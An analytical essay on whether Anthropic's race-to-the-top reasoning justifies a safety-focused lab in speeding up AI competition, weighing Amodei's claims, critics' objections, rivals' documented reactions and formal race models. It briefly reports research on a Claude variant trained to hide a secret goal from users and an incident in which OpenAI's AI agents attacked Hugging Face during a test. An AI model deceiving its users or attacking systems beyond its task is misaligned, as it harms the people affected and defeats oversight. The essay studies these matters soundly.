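# Does the race-to-the-top argument justify a safety-focused lab in speeding up the AI race?

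## The race-to-the-top claim and the objection to it

In a race to the top, AI developers copy or outdo one another's safety practices, whether to win recruits and customers, earn good publicity or satisfy the law. In a race to the bottom, they cut safety work to avoid falling behind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the race-to-the-top idea to explain why people who fear AI should build some of the most powerful AI. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021 because they worried about safety. It is the best-known safety lab, meaning a leading developer that says it exists to reduce AI risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that a careful leading company makes the others more careful too. Critics answer that such a company also speeds up its competitors. Some add that Anthropic has too much to gain from this reasoning to judge it fairly.

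### How AI companies compete

The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time, and the word also covers the few companies that build them. Anthropic's competitors include OpenAI, Google, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX and younger start-ups in the United States and China, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic files for potential record-breaking stock market debut*. A developer trains a model on huge numbers of specialised chips, sells access to it, and uses the proceeds and investors' money to train a more capable one. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and took in nearly $4.6 billion, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

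Almost a quarter of that revenue came from two customers with no long-term contract, who can leave when a rival releases a better model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, the newsletter writer thezvi links its slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared less well with the competition. Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. A developer's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival.

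### Amodei's statement of the theory

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) gives Amodei's fullest recent account of the claim and also calls for laws to slow the industry down. Amodei argues that the danger of AI depends on how companies train, test and release their systems, and is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says a company that makes these choices well can therefore lower the risk from everyone's models as well as its own. Other companies adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its responsible practices attract the best recruits, so rivals have to match those practices to hire the same people. Its detailed public analyses of risk improve society's oversight of the industry. Amodei concludes that a company run this way leaves the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist.

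That last claim compares what happened with what would have happened if the company had not acted. Nobody can observe the alternative, and much of the dispute is between competing guesses about it.

Of the ways Amodei expects to influence the industry, competition for recruits is the most like a race, because a rival loses people until it copies the practice that attracts them. He also describes it in the most detail. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, he writes, and many joined because of some practice X. He asks each of these recruits, "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". After a handful have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

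This is some evidence, but it is the recollection of one man with a stake in the claim. He names no company and no practice, and a company can be much more interested in a practice without adopting it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that the dynamic exists and thinks its effects are usually good. But he worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice to please their new employer, which gives the rival company a false idea of how much that practice matters to recruits. Recruits can also reward only what they can see from outside, and the practices that would prevent a catastrophe may be dull internal ones that candidates never hear of.

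Amodei describes the race to the top as an effort to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market-like forces to spread them. He distinguishes this from "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", a cruder argument that readers often mistake for his. In the cruder argument, the careful company has to arrive first and rivals matter only as companies to beat, whereas in Amodei's the benefit is that rivals change how they work. Each argument also weakens the case for the other, because a good example has no effect on companies that will never behave responsibly, and beating companies that do follow good examples is less urgent.

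Some close observers doubt that Anthropic keeps to the distinction. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and then to spend its lead on safety research. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, describes his former colleagues similarly. In a statement printed by the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he writes that they understand the risks well but are racing to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in 2024 and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), an open letter to its staff, reports a drift towards the same outlook. Zarkesh notes, among other things, that the company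 removed a promise to pause unilaterally from its published safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

CA23 infers a strategy from behaviour, and Coxon reports what he took his colleagues to believe, so neither settles what Amodei intends. But Amodei does apply part of the cruder argument to countries. He opposes a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He seems to think that American companies will respond to a good example, while authoritarian governments have to be outrun. These views are compatible, but the second gives a reason for speed that the race-to-the-top argument does not, so a defence of Anthropic that shifts from one to the other needs scrutiny.

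### The argument in steps

Written out as premises, the case for competing runs as follows.

1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not the careful company does.
2. A careful builder can change how the others build.
3. That influence is stronger at the frontier.
4. The gain from that influence exceeds the harm that the careful builder does by speeding up the field.
5. So the careful builder should compete at the frontier.

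People tend to grant the first premise quickly, since several companies and at least two countries are already working on AI. But "will build it anyway" leaves the timing open. If rivals would have reached the same models a year later without Anthropic, the premise would still be true, but that year might matter a good deal. Coxon also doubts that the race is as fixed as the premise implies. He thinks agreements between American developers to slow down have become more workable because of shocks such as the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test. In his view, accepting the race requires extraordinary confidence that no better path exists.

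Even some opponents support the second premise. CA23 lists among the points in Anthropic's favour that it has "probably counterfactually improved some of the safety practices of its competitors". How many practices improved and how much they matter are separate questions.

There are two different reasons for the third premise. The first is that a leading company influences others, and Amodei thinks this influence is weaker, though not absent, when the company does not lead. The second is that safety research may need advanced models. *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (Vox, 2023) described how Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, was working on a version of Claude with a secret goal that it hid from its users, to see whether standard training would remove the deception. Such work needs a model good enough to deceive, and Anthropic believed that it could not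 lead on safety without building advanced models. This would be a reason to work with frontier models even if no rival ever copied anything Anthropic did, but it is a weaker reason for selling them.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, and Amodei concedes a drawback there. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Acceleration here means how much sooner the whole field reaches a given level of capability because of one developer's actions. Capability means what models can do, as distinct from how safely they do it. Amodei and his critics therefore agree that Anthropic's position accelerates the field, but they disagree about how much, and about whether the benefit is larger than the harm. Anthropic cannot gain influence by being ahead without also causing acceleration.

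Amodei says the track record "validates the overall strategy", and he points out that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, most recently by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. This is good evidence that the company will accept losses for safety, but it doesn't measure how much sooner OpenAI or Google released products because Claude existed, which the fourth premise depends on.

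The harm also depends on what the lost time would have been worth. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, acceleration did little harm in the company's early years but does much more now, and the same conduct could pass the test in 2023 and fail it in 2026. A critic can reply that early haste also brings the dangerous stage forward, so the time is lost unless someone slows down later to recover it.

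The gain is just as uncertain. The newsletter writer thezvi describes Anthropic as running two races, one towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and one towards better safety practice, and as drawing its rivals into both. The description of a race to superintelligence is his, and Amodei admits only to accelerating the field, but thezvi's objection does not depend on that description. If the practices that rivals copy still fall well short of what the most powerful systems will need, as thezvi believes, then even complete success in getting them copied brings little benefit, and accelerating the field is a large risk to take for it.

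Even if all four premises are true, the step from them to "should" is open to challenge. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors, and gives no confident answer. But So8res does insist that anyone who does this has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

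### Two objections that often travel together

Critics of Anthropic tend to make two complaints together. The first is the causal claim that, by taking part, the company adds to the competitive pressure on everyone else and does more harm than good. This disputes the fourth premise. Zarkesh makes the claim clearly in a letter, writing that Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race" by pushing the frontier itself, by helping Chinese developers who train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (distillation), and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. Zarkesh credits the company for its safety precedents and published research, but still finds the net effect hard to justify. This is an informed insider's judgement, but like Amodei's, it is not a measurement.

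The other complaint is that the race to the top is a rationalization, which people adopt because it supports what they already want to do. This criticizes the reasoner and may leave the argument's premises unexamined. So8res calls the claim to race more safely than the competition an "excuse". In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which amounts to saying that the company does not believe its own warnings. Rationalization is a milder charge, because people usually believe their rationalizations. Zarkesh writes of not seeing the full extent of "my own motivated reasoning" until after leaving the company.

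The causal objection can succeed even if the people it is aimed at are completely sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The article also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff are genuinely concerned but thought the company harmful because, if even the worried people are building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, takes Amodei's worries at face value but still looks for weaknesses in his proposal. Zarkesh is also confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

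Conversely, the fourth premise could be true even if Anthropic's founders settled on the race to the top because it let them build what they had always wanted to build and get rich doing it. The seven of them own nearly 500 million shares in the company, according to Daily Sabah. Karpf (2026) similarly observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the man now warning about a commercial race is currently winning it. But a rival that tightened its safety tests after losing recruits to Anthropic would have done so whatever the founders' reasons were.

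Motive does affect how far one should trust testimony. Amodei's story about the recruits and his judgement of the track record both rest on his word, so a reader who suspects him has good reason to want evidence from the rivals' side. Some of that evidence exists. Outsiders can check which safety practices OpenAI, Google and others took up after Anthropic did, and how those companies changed their releases and spending when Claude improved. A column in Mint, *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, therefore goes too far when it calls the company's reasoning "unfalsifiable circular logic".

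## How a safety lab's models and spending push rivals to go faster

Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the field. The size of the effect depends on how OpenAI, Google and other rivals respond when Claude improves, and some of their responses are now documented.

When Anthropic released Claude 3, its first models to rival OpenAI's GPT-4, in March 2024, many people who worry about AI risk complained that the release was bad for "race dynamics". One participant in the online debate thought this phrase blurred several mechanisms together, and listed them separately. OpenAI might release its next model sooner by cutting safety tests. It might move staff and chips from safety research to capabilities, or give safety a smaller share of any it acquired later. Rivals might also learn from Claude, through published details, through employees who talked or changed jobs, or by seeing from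 a new feature where to direct their own research. And Anthropic would attract more money. The participant doubted that Claude 3 would make OpenAI release anything sooner, and guessed that leaked knowledge would bring advanced AI forward by three months at worst.

Anthropic's strongest documented effect on its rivals came later, from Claude Code, a tool launched in 2025 that writes, runs and fixes software with little supervision.

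### Products that take customers

When a developer sells a better product, its rivals lose customers and the revenue that would fund their next models. They can respond by improving their own product, moving people and chips to it, or bringing forward the release of products they have already built.

OpenAI has done the first two, and its managers have said why. An early report by Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati, *OpenAI, in Duel With Anthropic, Doubles Down on AI That Writes Software*, described the company putting more effort into programming tools because of competition from Anthropic. By December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's coding tools and reputation for safety had made it a favourite of businesses, and especially of software engineers. If a reputation for safety wins customers, it gives rivals a reason to become safer, as Amodei hopes, but it also gives them a reason to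 hurry, because they are losing revenue.

On February 2, 2026, as competition with Claude Code grew, OpenAI launched a desktop app for Codex, its own coding agent (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*). Three days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Constellation Research (2026) called them "dueling models" in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex*. According to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026), the two launches came within minutes of each other, and OpenAI ran a Super Bowl advertisement for the Codex app instead of ChatGPT.

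Neither company can have built its model in response to the other's launch, because nobody trains a frontier model in a few minutes. At most, one of them timed its launch with the other in mind. The April releases call for similar caution. OpenAI overhauled Codex on April 16, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex’s agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026) treated as hitting back at Anthropic. It then released GPT-5.5 on April 23, one week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). A competitor's launch can lead a company to release a finished model some weeks early. Customers then get that model sooner, but the next one comes sooner only if the early release brings in money or data, or frees people to start on it.

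Statements by OpenAI's managers to their staff are better evidence. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told employees that the company could not let itself be "distracted by side quests" and had to concentrate on coding and business customers. She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and said "We are very much acting as if it's a code red", though she saw little sense in declaring codes for everything, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*, which relays the same Wall Street Journal report, names Anthropic's rise as the immediate trigger for the change. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) also reports her instruction. OpenAI then shut down Sora, its video generator, to free computing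 power for other models.

The participant in the Claude 3 debate partly foresaw this, arguing that if Anthropic pressed OpenAI harder, OpenAI could take resources from projects such as Sora and its business products and avoid the criticism that cutting safety work would bring. OpenAI did drop Sora, though it expanded its business products. The participant was less accurate about safety. One reassurance in 2024 was that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, and that the public would surely hear if it broke up the team. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, two months after Claude 3, when its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had taken a back seat to products, and soon joined Anthropic. But he also described a long-running disagreement with OpenAI's leadership, and nobody has shown that Claude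 3 played any part in it.

Google also reacted by forming a team to improve its Gemini models' programming, partly because its researchers thought Anthropic's tools were better, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*. Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously run the first and largest stage of training for the Gemini models, led the team. Some months later, Woo reported in *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team* that Google was reorganising the team because it was still struggling to catch up. So a rival can react strongly and still gain little, at least for a while.

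These cases are good evidence that Anthropic changed what its rivals worked on. They are weaker evidence that it made the whole field faster, because OpenAI already had the chips it took from Sora. But a company can bring powerful AI closer without buying more chips if it moves them from video generation to coding, because better coding models speed up AI research far more than better video generators do.

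### Money and computing

A developer that raises billions and signs long-term computing contracts makes chips and data centres more expensive for everyone else. Its rivals then have to raise more money to keep up, and their investors expect bigger results. Higher costs can also keep weaker developers out of the race.

There is little published evidence that a safety lab's models and spending push rivals to go faster, and some of it suggests the opposite. In February 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in venture capital received, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly pivoting to a focus on business and productivity only*. Pressure to spend more should have raised OpenAI's plans, but Futurism reported that at about this time OpenAI said it would spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, down from an original $1.4 trillion. However, a 2030 target is a poor guide to what OpenAI spends this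 year, and it may have cut the original figure because it was unrealistic.

Anthropic's own purchases are also small beside the industry's. It spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, about 1 percent of the $650 billion that four cloud companies planned to spend in 2026, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 pushes the envelope*. This comparison slightly understates Anthropic's influence, because the years differ and cloud companies decide how much to build partly based on how much they expect Anthropic and its competitors to rent.

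Anthropic's defenders often say that its investors would otherwise have funded another AI developer, probably a less careful one. Amazon and Google are both large investors in Anthropic, and Google could have spent the money on Gemini. Sceptics answer that OpenAI has had no visible trouble raising funds, so Anthropic's money probably added to the industry's total. Both could be partly right, depending on the period. Factories can produce only so many advanced chips in a year, so a chip that Anthropic rents is one that somebody else cannot use. Anthropic has even agreed a computing partnership with SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it, according to the related announcements listed in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Over several years, strong demand leads manufacturers and cloud companies to build more capacity. A developer's spending may therefore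 do little to speed up the field at first and more later, when the new capacity opens.

### Copied methods and copied answers

Even rivals that lose no customers to a leading developer can learn from it, most obviously by reading what it publishes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that developers with the most computing power have produced many of the field's most notable innovations. Its examples, which it credits to OpenAI and Google, are modern language models, reasoning models and scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves as its size and training data grow). Several of Anthropic's founders, including Amodei, made their best-known contribution to competitors before Anthropic existed, when they co-wrote the main paper on scaling laws at OpenAI in 2020.

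Rivals can also learn from seeing a product. The participant in the Claude 3 debate thought this was the most likely kind of leak, because a skilled researcher who sees a new ability can often guess how a company trained it. Claude Code gave rivals a much larger hint by showing that a model could do long programming tasks and that businesses would pay for it.

Counts exist for distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. The dispute is over developers who distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's rules.

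Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had done this to Claude, which it does not sell in China. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and 150,000 from DeepSeek. The developers focused on Claude's strengths, such as programming, using software tools and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful training material.

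Anthropic released a new model while it was watching MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. This comes close to a controlled test of a rival's reaction, because the cause is clear and the speed and size of the response are known. But Anthropic could not observe how much MiniMax's own model improved.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, tried to estimate how much distillation had helped Chinese labs. He thought DeepSeek's use was too small to matter. For MiniMax and Moonshot, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per exchange, or 150 billion to 400 billion in total. A comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion, so he concluded that the two companies had taken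 enough to improve their models meaningfully. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to their abilities, or that anyone could easily translate it into months gained.

His reasons show that this channel is limited, because copied answers help most at the start of the later stages of training, when a model learns from worked examples. Developers then rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts, and they have to generate those attempts with their own chips. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning grows. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from a different newsletter, similarly concludes that losing the shortcut would be a temporary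 setback for some Chinese developers, mostly the independent start-ups, and would matter less to the big technology companies.

The Chinese companies would also have other models to learn from. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had got round its restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. In February 2026, Lambert thought Claude Opus 4.6 was better than other models for training agent-like behaviour, but expected them to catch up within months. Without Claude, the Chinese companies might have been delayed by those months.

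Anthropic argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, and uses this to defend American limits on chip exports. If it is right, selling Claude speeds up the competitors that Amodei least wants to see ahead. If Lambert is right, both this harm and the danger Anthropic warns about are smaller. Anthropic is trying to block the copying with stricter account checks and software that detects suspicious traffic. Lambert thinks the copying is almost impossible to prevent completely while companies sell access to their best models through an API, and he expects no leading developer to stop doing so.

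### Staff who leave with know-how

Much of what a developer knows about training models is in its employees' heads, and California, home to most of the leading American developers, does not let employers stop their staff from joining a competitor. The largest known transfer of knowledge this way created Anthropic. Amodei and several other founders had built GPT-3 at OpenAI, and they brought with them an understanding of large models that few people elsewhere had. A critic who argues that such departures speed up the race should start with this one, because it turned one leading developer into two.

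There is much less evidence of people leaving Anthropic and speeding up its rivals. OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the popular agent program OpenClaw, in February 2026, but he was an independent developer. Few Anthropic staff seem likely to leave for Chinese labs. Epoch AI estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and suggests this is part of why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

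Unlike the others, this channel creates a risk from frontier research itself, because employees can talk at parties or change jobs even if their company never sells anything. Amodei relies on the same exchanges between companies to spread good practice, but an engineer who changes jobs can also bring the new employer a better way to train a model.

### AI that does AI research

Using AI to build AI puts a different sort of pressure on rivals, because a company that does it well may improve faster from then on. Goldstein (2026) recounts in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that in June 2026 Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was producing eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80 percent of its code. In the same report, Anthropic called for developers to find a way to slow down together, but said one of them would hesitate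 to go first because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, wrote to staff that to win "the final sprint" they must close the gap in agents and "turn our models into primary developers". He required every engineer on Gemini to use AI agents for complex tasks, and told employees that better coding was a step towards AI that could improve itself. Google ranks teams by how much they use its internal coding tool, and Meta keeps a similar count. Sherwood News' *Google DeepMind builds strike team to catch up to Anthropic models* also describes self-improving AI as the aim of the new team. Brin's memo is the best support for Zarkesh's charge that Anthropic pushed its rivals towards recursive self-improvement, because it links that goal to a gap Google's own staff saw between Claude and Gemini.

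However, eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, partly because researchers also have to test their ideas on scarce chips. Anthropic also produced these figures about itself. And Google would surely have wanted to automate its engineers' work anyway, so Anthropic is responsible at most for making Google start earlier.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much that might be. Suppose the field needs 24 months of work at today's speed to reach some dangerous level of capability, and coding agents double the speed once developers adopt them. If developers adopt them after 12 months, the other 12 months of work take six, and the field reaches that level in month 18. If competition makes developers adopt them after nine months instead, the remaining 15 months of work take seven and a half, and the field gets there in month 16.5, a month and a half sooner. In general,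 if agents multiply the speed of work by *s* and developers adopt them *d* months earlier, the field gets there *d*(1 − 1/*s*) months sooner. This gets closer to *d* as the agents improve but never exceeds it.

The real process is more complicated than the example, because better models also help build better agents. Even so, the example suggests that a push from one competitor is more likely to take away months than years, unless it brought adoption forward by years. But the lost months would come late, in the period when Amodei thinks extra time is most valuable.

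### The rivals' own reasons

None of these companies needed a push from Anthropic to start racing. ChatGPT alarmed Google when OpenAI released it in November 2022, after Anthropic had decided not to release its own chatbot. Meta published its first Llama model in February 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic opened Claude to the public, and Musk founded xAI that year to compete with OpenAI. Many Americans saw DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 as a "Sputnik moment", and Goldstein describes a Chinese government determined to erase the American advantage in computing.

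OpenAI's best-known alarm had little to do with Anthropic either. Altman declared a "code red" in late 2025 after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. Simo denied that GPT-5.2, released that December, was a direct result of the code red, so even a quick launch may not be a reaction to a rival. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to work on coding tools before Claude Code. According to Woo and colleagues, ChatGPT had become a multibillion-dollar business in large part because programmers used it, so OpenAI would have worked on these tools whoever its competitors were.

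This evidence rules out the strongest version of the charge, that Anthropic started the race or that the others would stop if it stopped. But Anthropic may still have added to the pressure. A lab with two close rivals may move faster than a lab with one, and the March meeting at OpenAI is hard to explain without Anthropic.

### What a measurement would need

No published study seems to isolate how much one developer has sped up the whole field. This is hard to measure because companies release models so often that any reaction to Claude overlaps with reactions to Gemini and GPT. Each company also prepares for launches it expects from the others, so it can respond to a launch before it happens.

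Most of the useful data is inside the companies. A researcher would want each developer's planned release dates from before a competitor's launch, its actual release dates, and the number of days it spent on safety tests. Monthly records of computing power by project would show whether a company responded to Anthropic by adding chips or by moving them from a project like Sora. Investors' records could help show whether they moved money between developers or added more.

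Outsiders could make a rougher estimate by comparing rivals' progress in coding with their progress in generating images, sound and video, which Anthropic has stayed out of. If progress sped up more in coding after Claude Code appeared, that would suggest Anthropic had some effect. But businesses wanted coding tools anyway, which could explain the speedup. OpenAI's decision to drop Sora also makes video a poor comparison, because pressure to improve at coding itself slowed the work on video.

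In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from release because it could find weaknesses in software. This offers a better chance to tell whether rivals speed up because of news about a capability or because of lost sales, since competitors learned what the model could do but did not lose ordinary customers to it. If their internal records showed that they hurried as much after Mythos as after Claude Code, then news of a capability would be enough to speed them up, and holding back a product would do little to prevent it. If they hardly reacted, most of the pressure would come from lost sales, and a safety lab could relieve it by building advanced models for research and selling less access to them.

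## When one more careful competitor raises or lowers total risk

Knowing how much Anthropic has sped up AI would settle only half of the dispute, because a lab that brings dangerous AI three months closer could still leave everyone safer if it made the other developers careful enough. Weighing the two effects requires knowing roughly how developers trade safety against speed and how they react when another developer joins them. Economists and philosophers have modeled this with simple mathematics. In most of their models an extra competitor raises the risk, but most of the models also leave out what Amodei thinks a careful competitor contributes.

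### Why an extra team usually adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work builds on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

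A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. At *μ* = 1, dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the full capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. At *μ* = 4, it gains only a quarter of that gap.

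Armstrong and his co-authors solve the model for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, not even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. In each case they look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own choice.

The case in which nobody knows anything is the easiest to follow. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, however many rivals it has. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also runs an extra risk of *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

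An extra team therefore lowers every team's safety. It makes each team less likely to win, and a team suffers from its own recklessness only when it wins, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. With *μ* = 1 and full hostility, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With three teams, each chooses one third, and the risk is 67 percent.

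When each team knows its own capability, strong teams take more precautions and weak teams take more risks. An extra team makes a team of any given strength less careful, but it also makes a weak winner less likely. If capability matters enough, the benefit of a stronger winner exceeds the harm from reduced care, and the extra team lowers the total risk.

When every team knows every team's capability, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, because the second team would then have to take too much risk to catch up. The average lead in this model is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so adding a third team shrinks it from a third of the range of capability to a quarter. With a smaller lead, the leader chooses a lower safety level.

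These are the risks that the formulas give when hostility is 0.5:

| What teams know | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Three teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 4 | Three teams, *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 63% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

The leading AI companies are probably closest to the bottom row. They sell their models to the same customers and publish test scores, though each has unreleased models that the others cannot examine. If Amodei is right that American developers are at most a few months apart, their leads are small, and in this model developers with small leads take few precautions.

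Knowing more about rivals can also reduce the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model states racing for a dangerous military technology. In the model, states compete less when they discover they are far apart and race harder when they discover they are close.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams differ only in capability. All the teams have the same goals and follow the same rule for choosing safety, so no team can be more careful than the others out of conviction, and a team's precautions affect the others only through its score. Teams don't learn safety methods from one another, and recruits and customers don't prefer careful teams. Precautions always lower a team's score, so the model allows a race to the bottom but rules out a race to the top by assumption. The model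 also leaves out acceleration, because finishing early is no more dangerous than finishing late.

In the model, a newcomer could help by lowering hostility. Safety depends on hostility multiplied by the number of teams, at least when no team knows any team's capability. A third team would not reduce safety if its arrival lowered hostility by a third. Anthropic does not seem to have had that effect on OpenAI, whose managers treated Anthropic's success in coding as an emergency.

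In the model's race with *μ* = 1, full hostility and no information, two ordinary teams produce a risk of 50 percent and three produce 67 percent. Suppose instead that the third team always takes complete precautions and the other two know it. The careful team wins only about 4 percent of the time. The other two lower their safety slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48, because they have one more rival to beat, and the total risk stays almost exactly at 50 percent. Adding a perfectly careful lab here raises risk far less than adding an ordinary one, but it doesn't noticeably reduce risk, because the careful lab hardly ever wins and the other teams don't copy it.

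A newer model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), gives a similar result. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. The race starts when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that arrive early have a better chance at a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Each lab therefore keeps all the advantage of its speed but bears only part of the danger.

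With Gan's inputs, two labs finish in about 28 months with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Three finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance, and four or five in under 15 months with an 81 percent chance. A rule that held all three labs to the pace that is best for them jointly would lengthen the time to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. Gan takes the 75 percent as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons between cases are more informative than the individual figures.

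Gan also considers the case where only one of the three labs slows to the jointly best pace. The other two cut the share of computing they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. But 57 percent is slightly more than the 53 percent risk in a race between two labs with no careful third one. Gan does not make this comparison, and it needs care because the model divides the same total danger among however many labs there are. Still, it fits the result above that a careful, slow lab that others don't copy leaves the risk roughly where it would have been without that lab.

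*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. A new public project that put safety ahead of speed could have the same effect. But when more firms share the same resources, each firm shifts towards speed, and beyond a certain number of firms they all race even though each expects to be worse off for it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

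This is the closest the formal literature comes to supporting a careful entrant. However, Anthropic needs customers and investors, and a government project does not. Rivals must also believe the commitment, which is harder when a company has removed the promise to pause from its safety policy.

### When rivals respond to caution with caution

Whether rivals follow a careful company depends on what they stand to gain or lose by doing so. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

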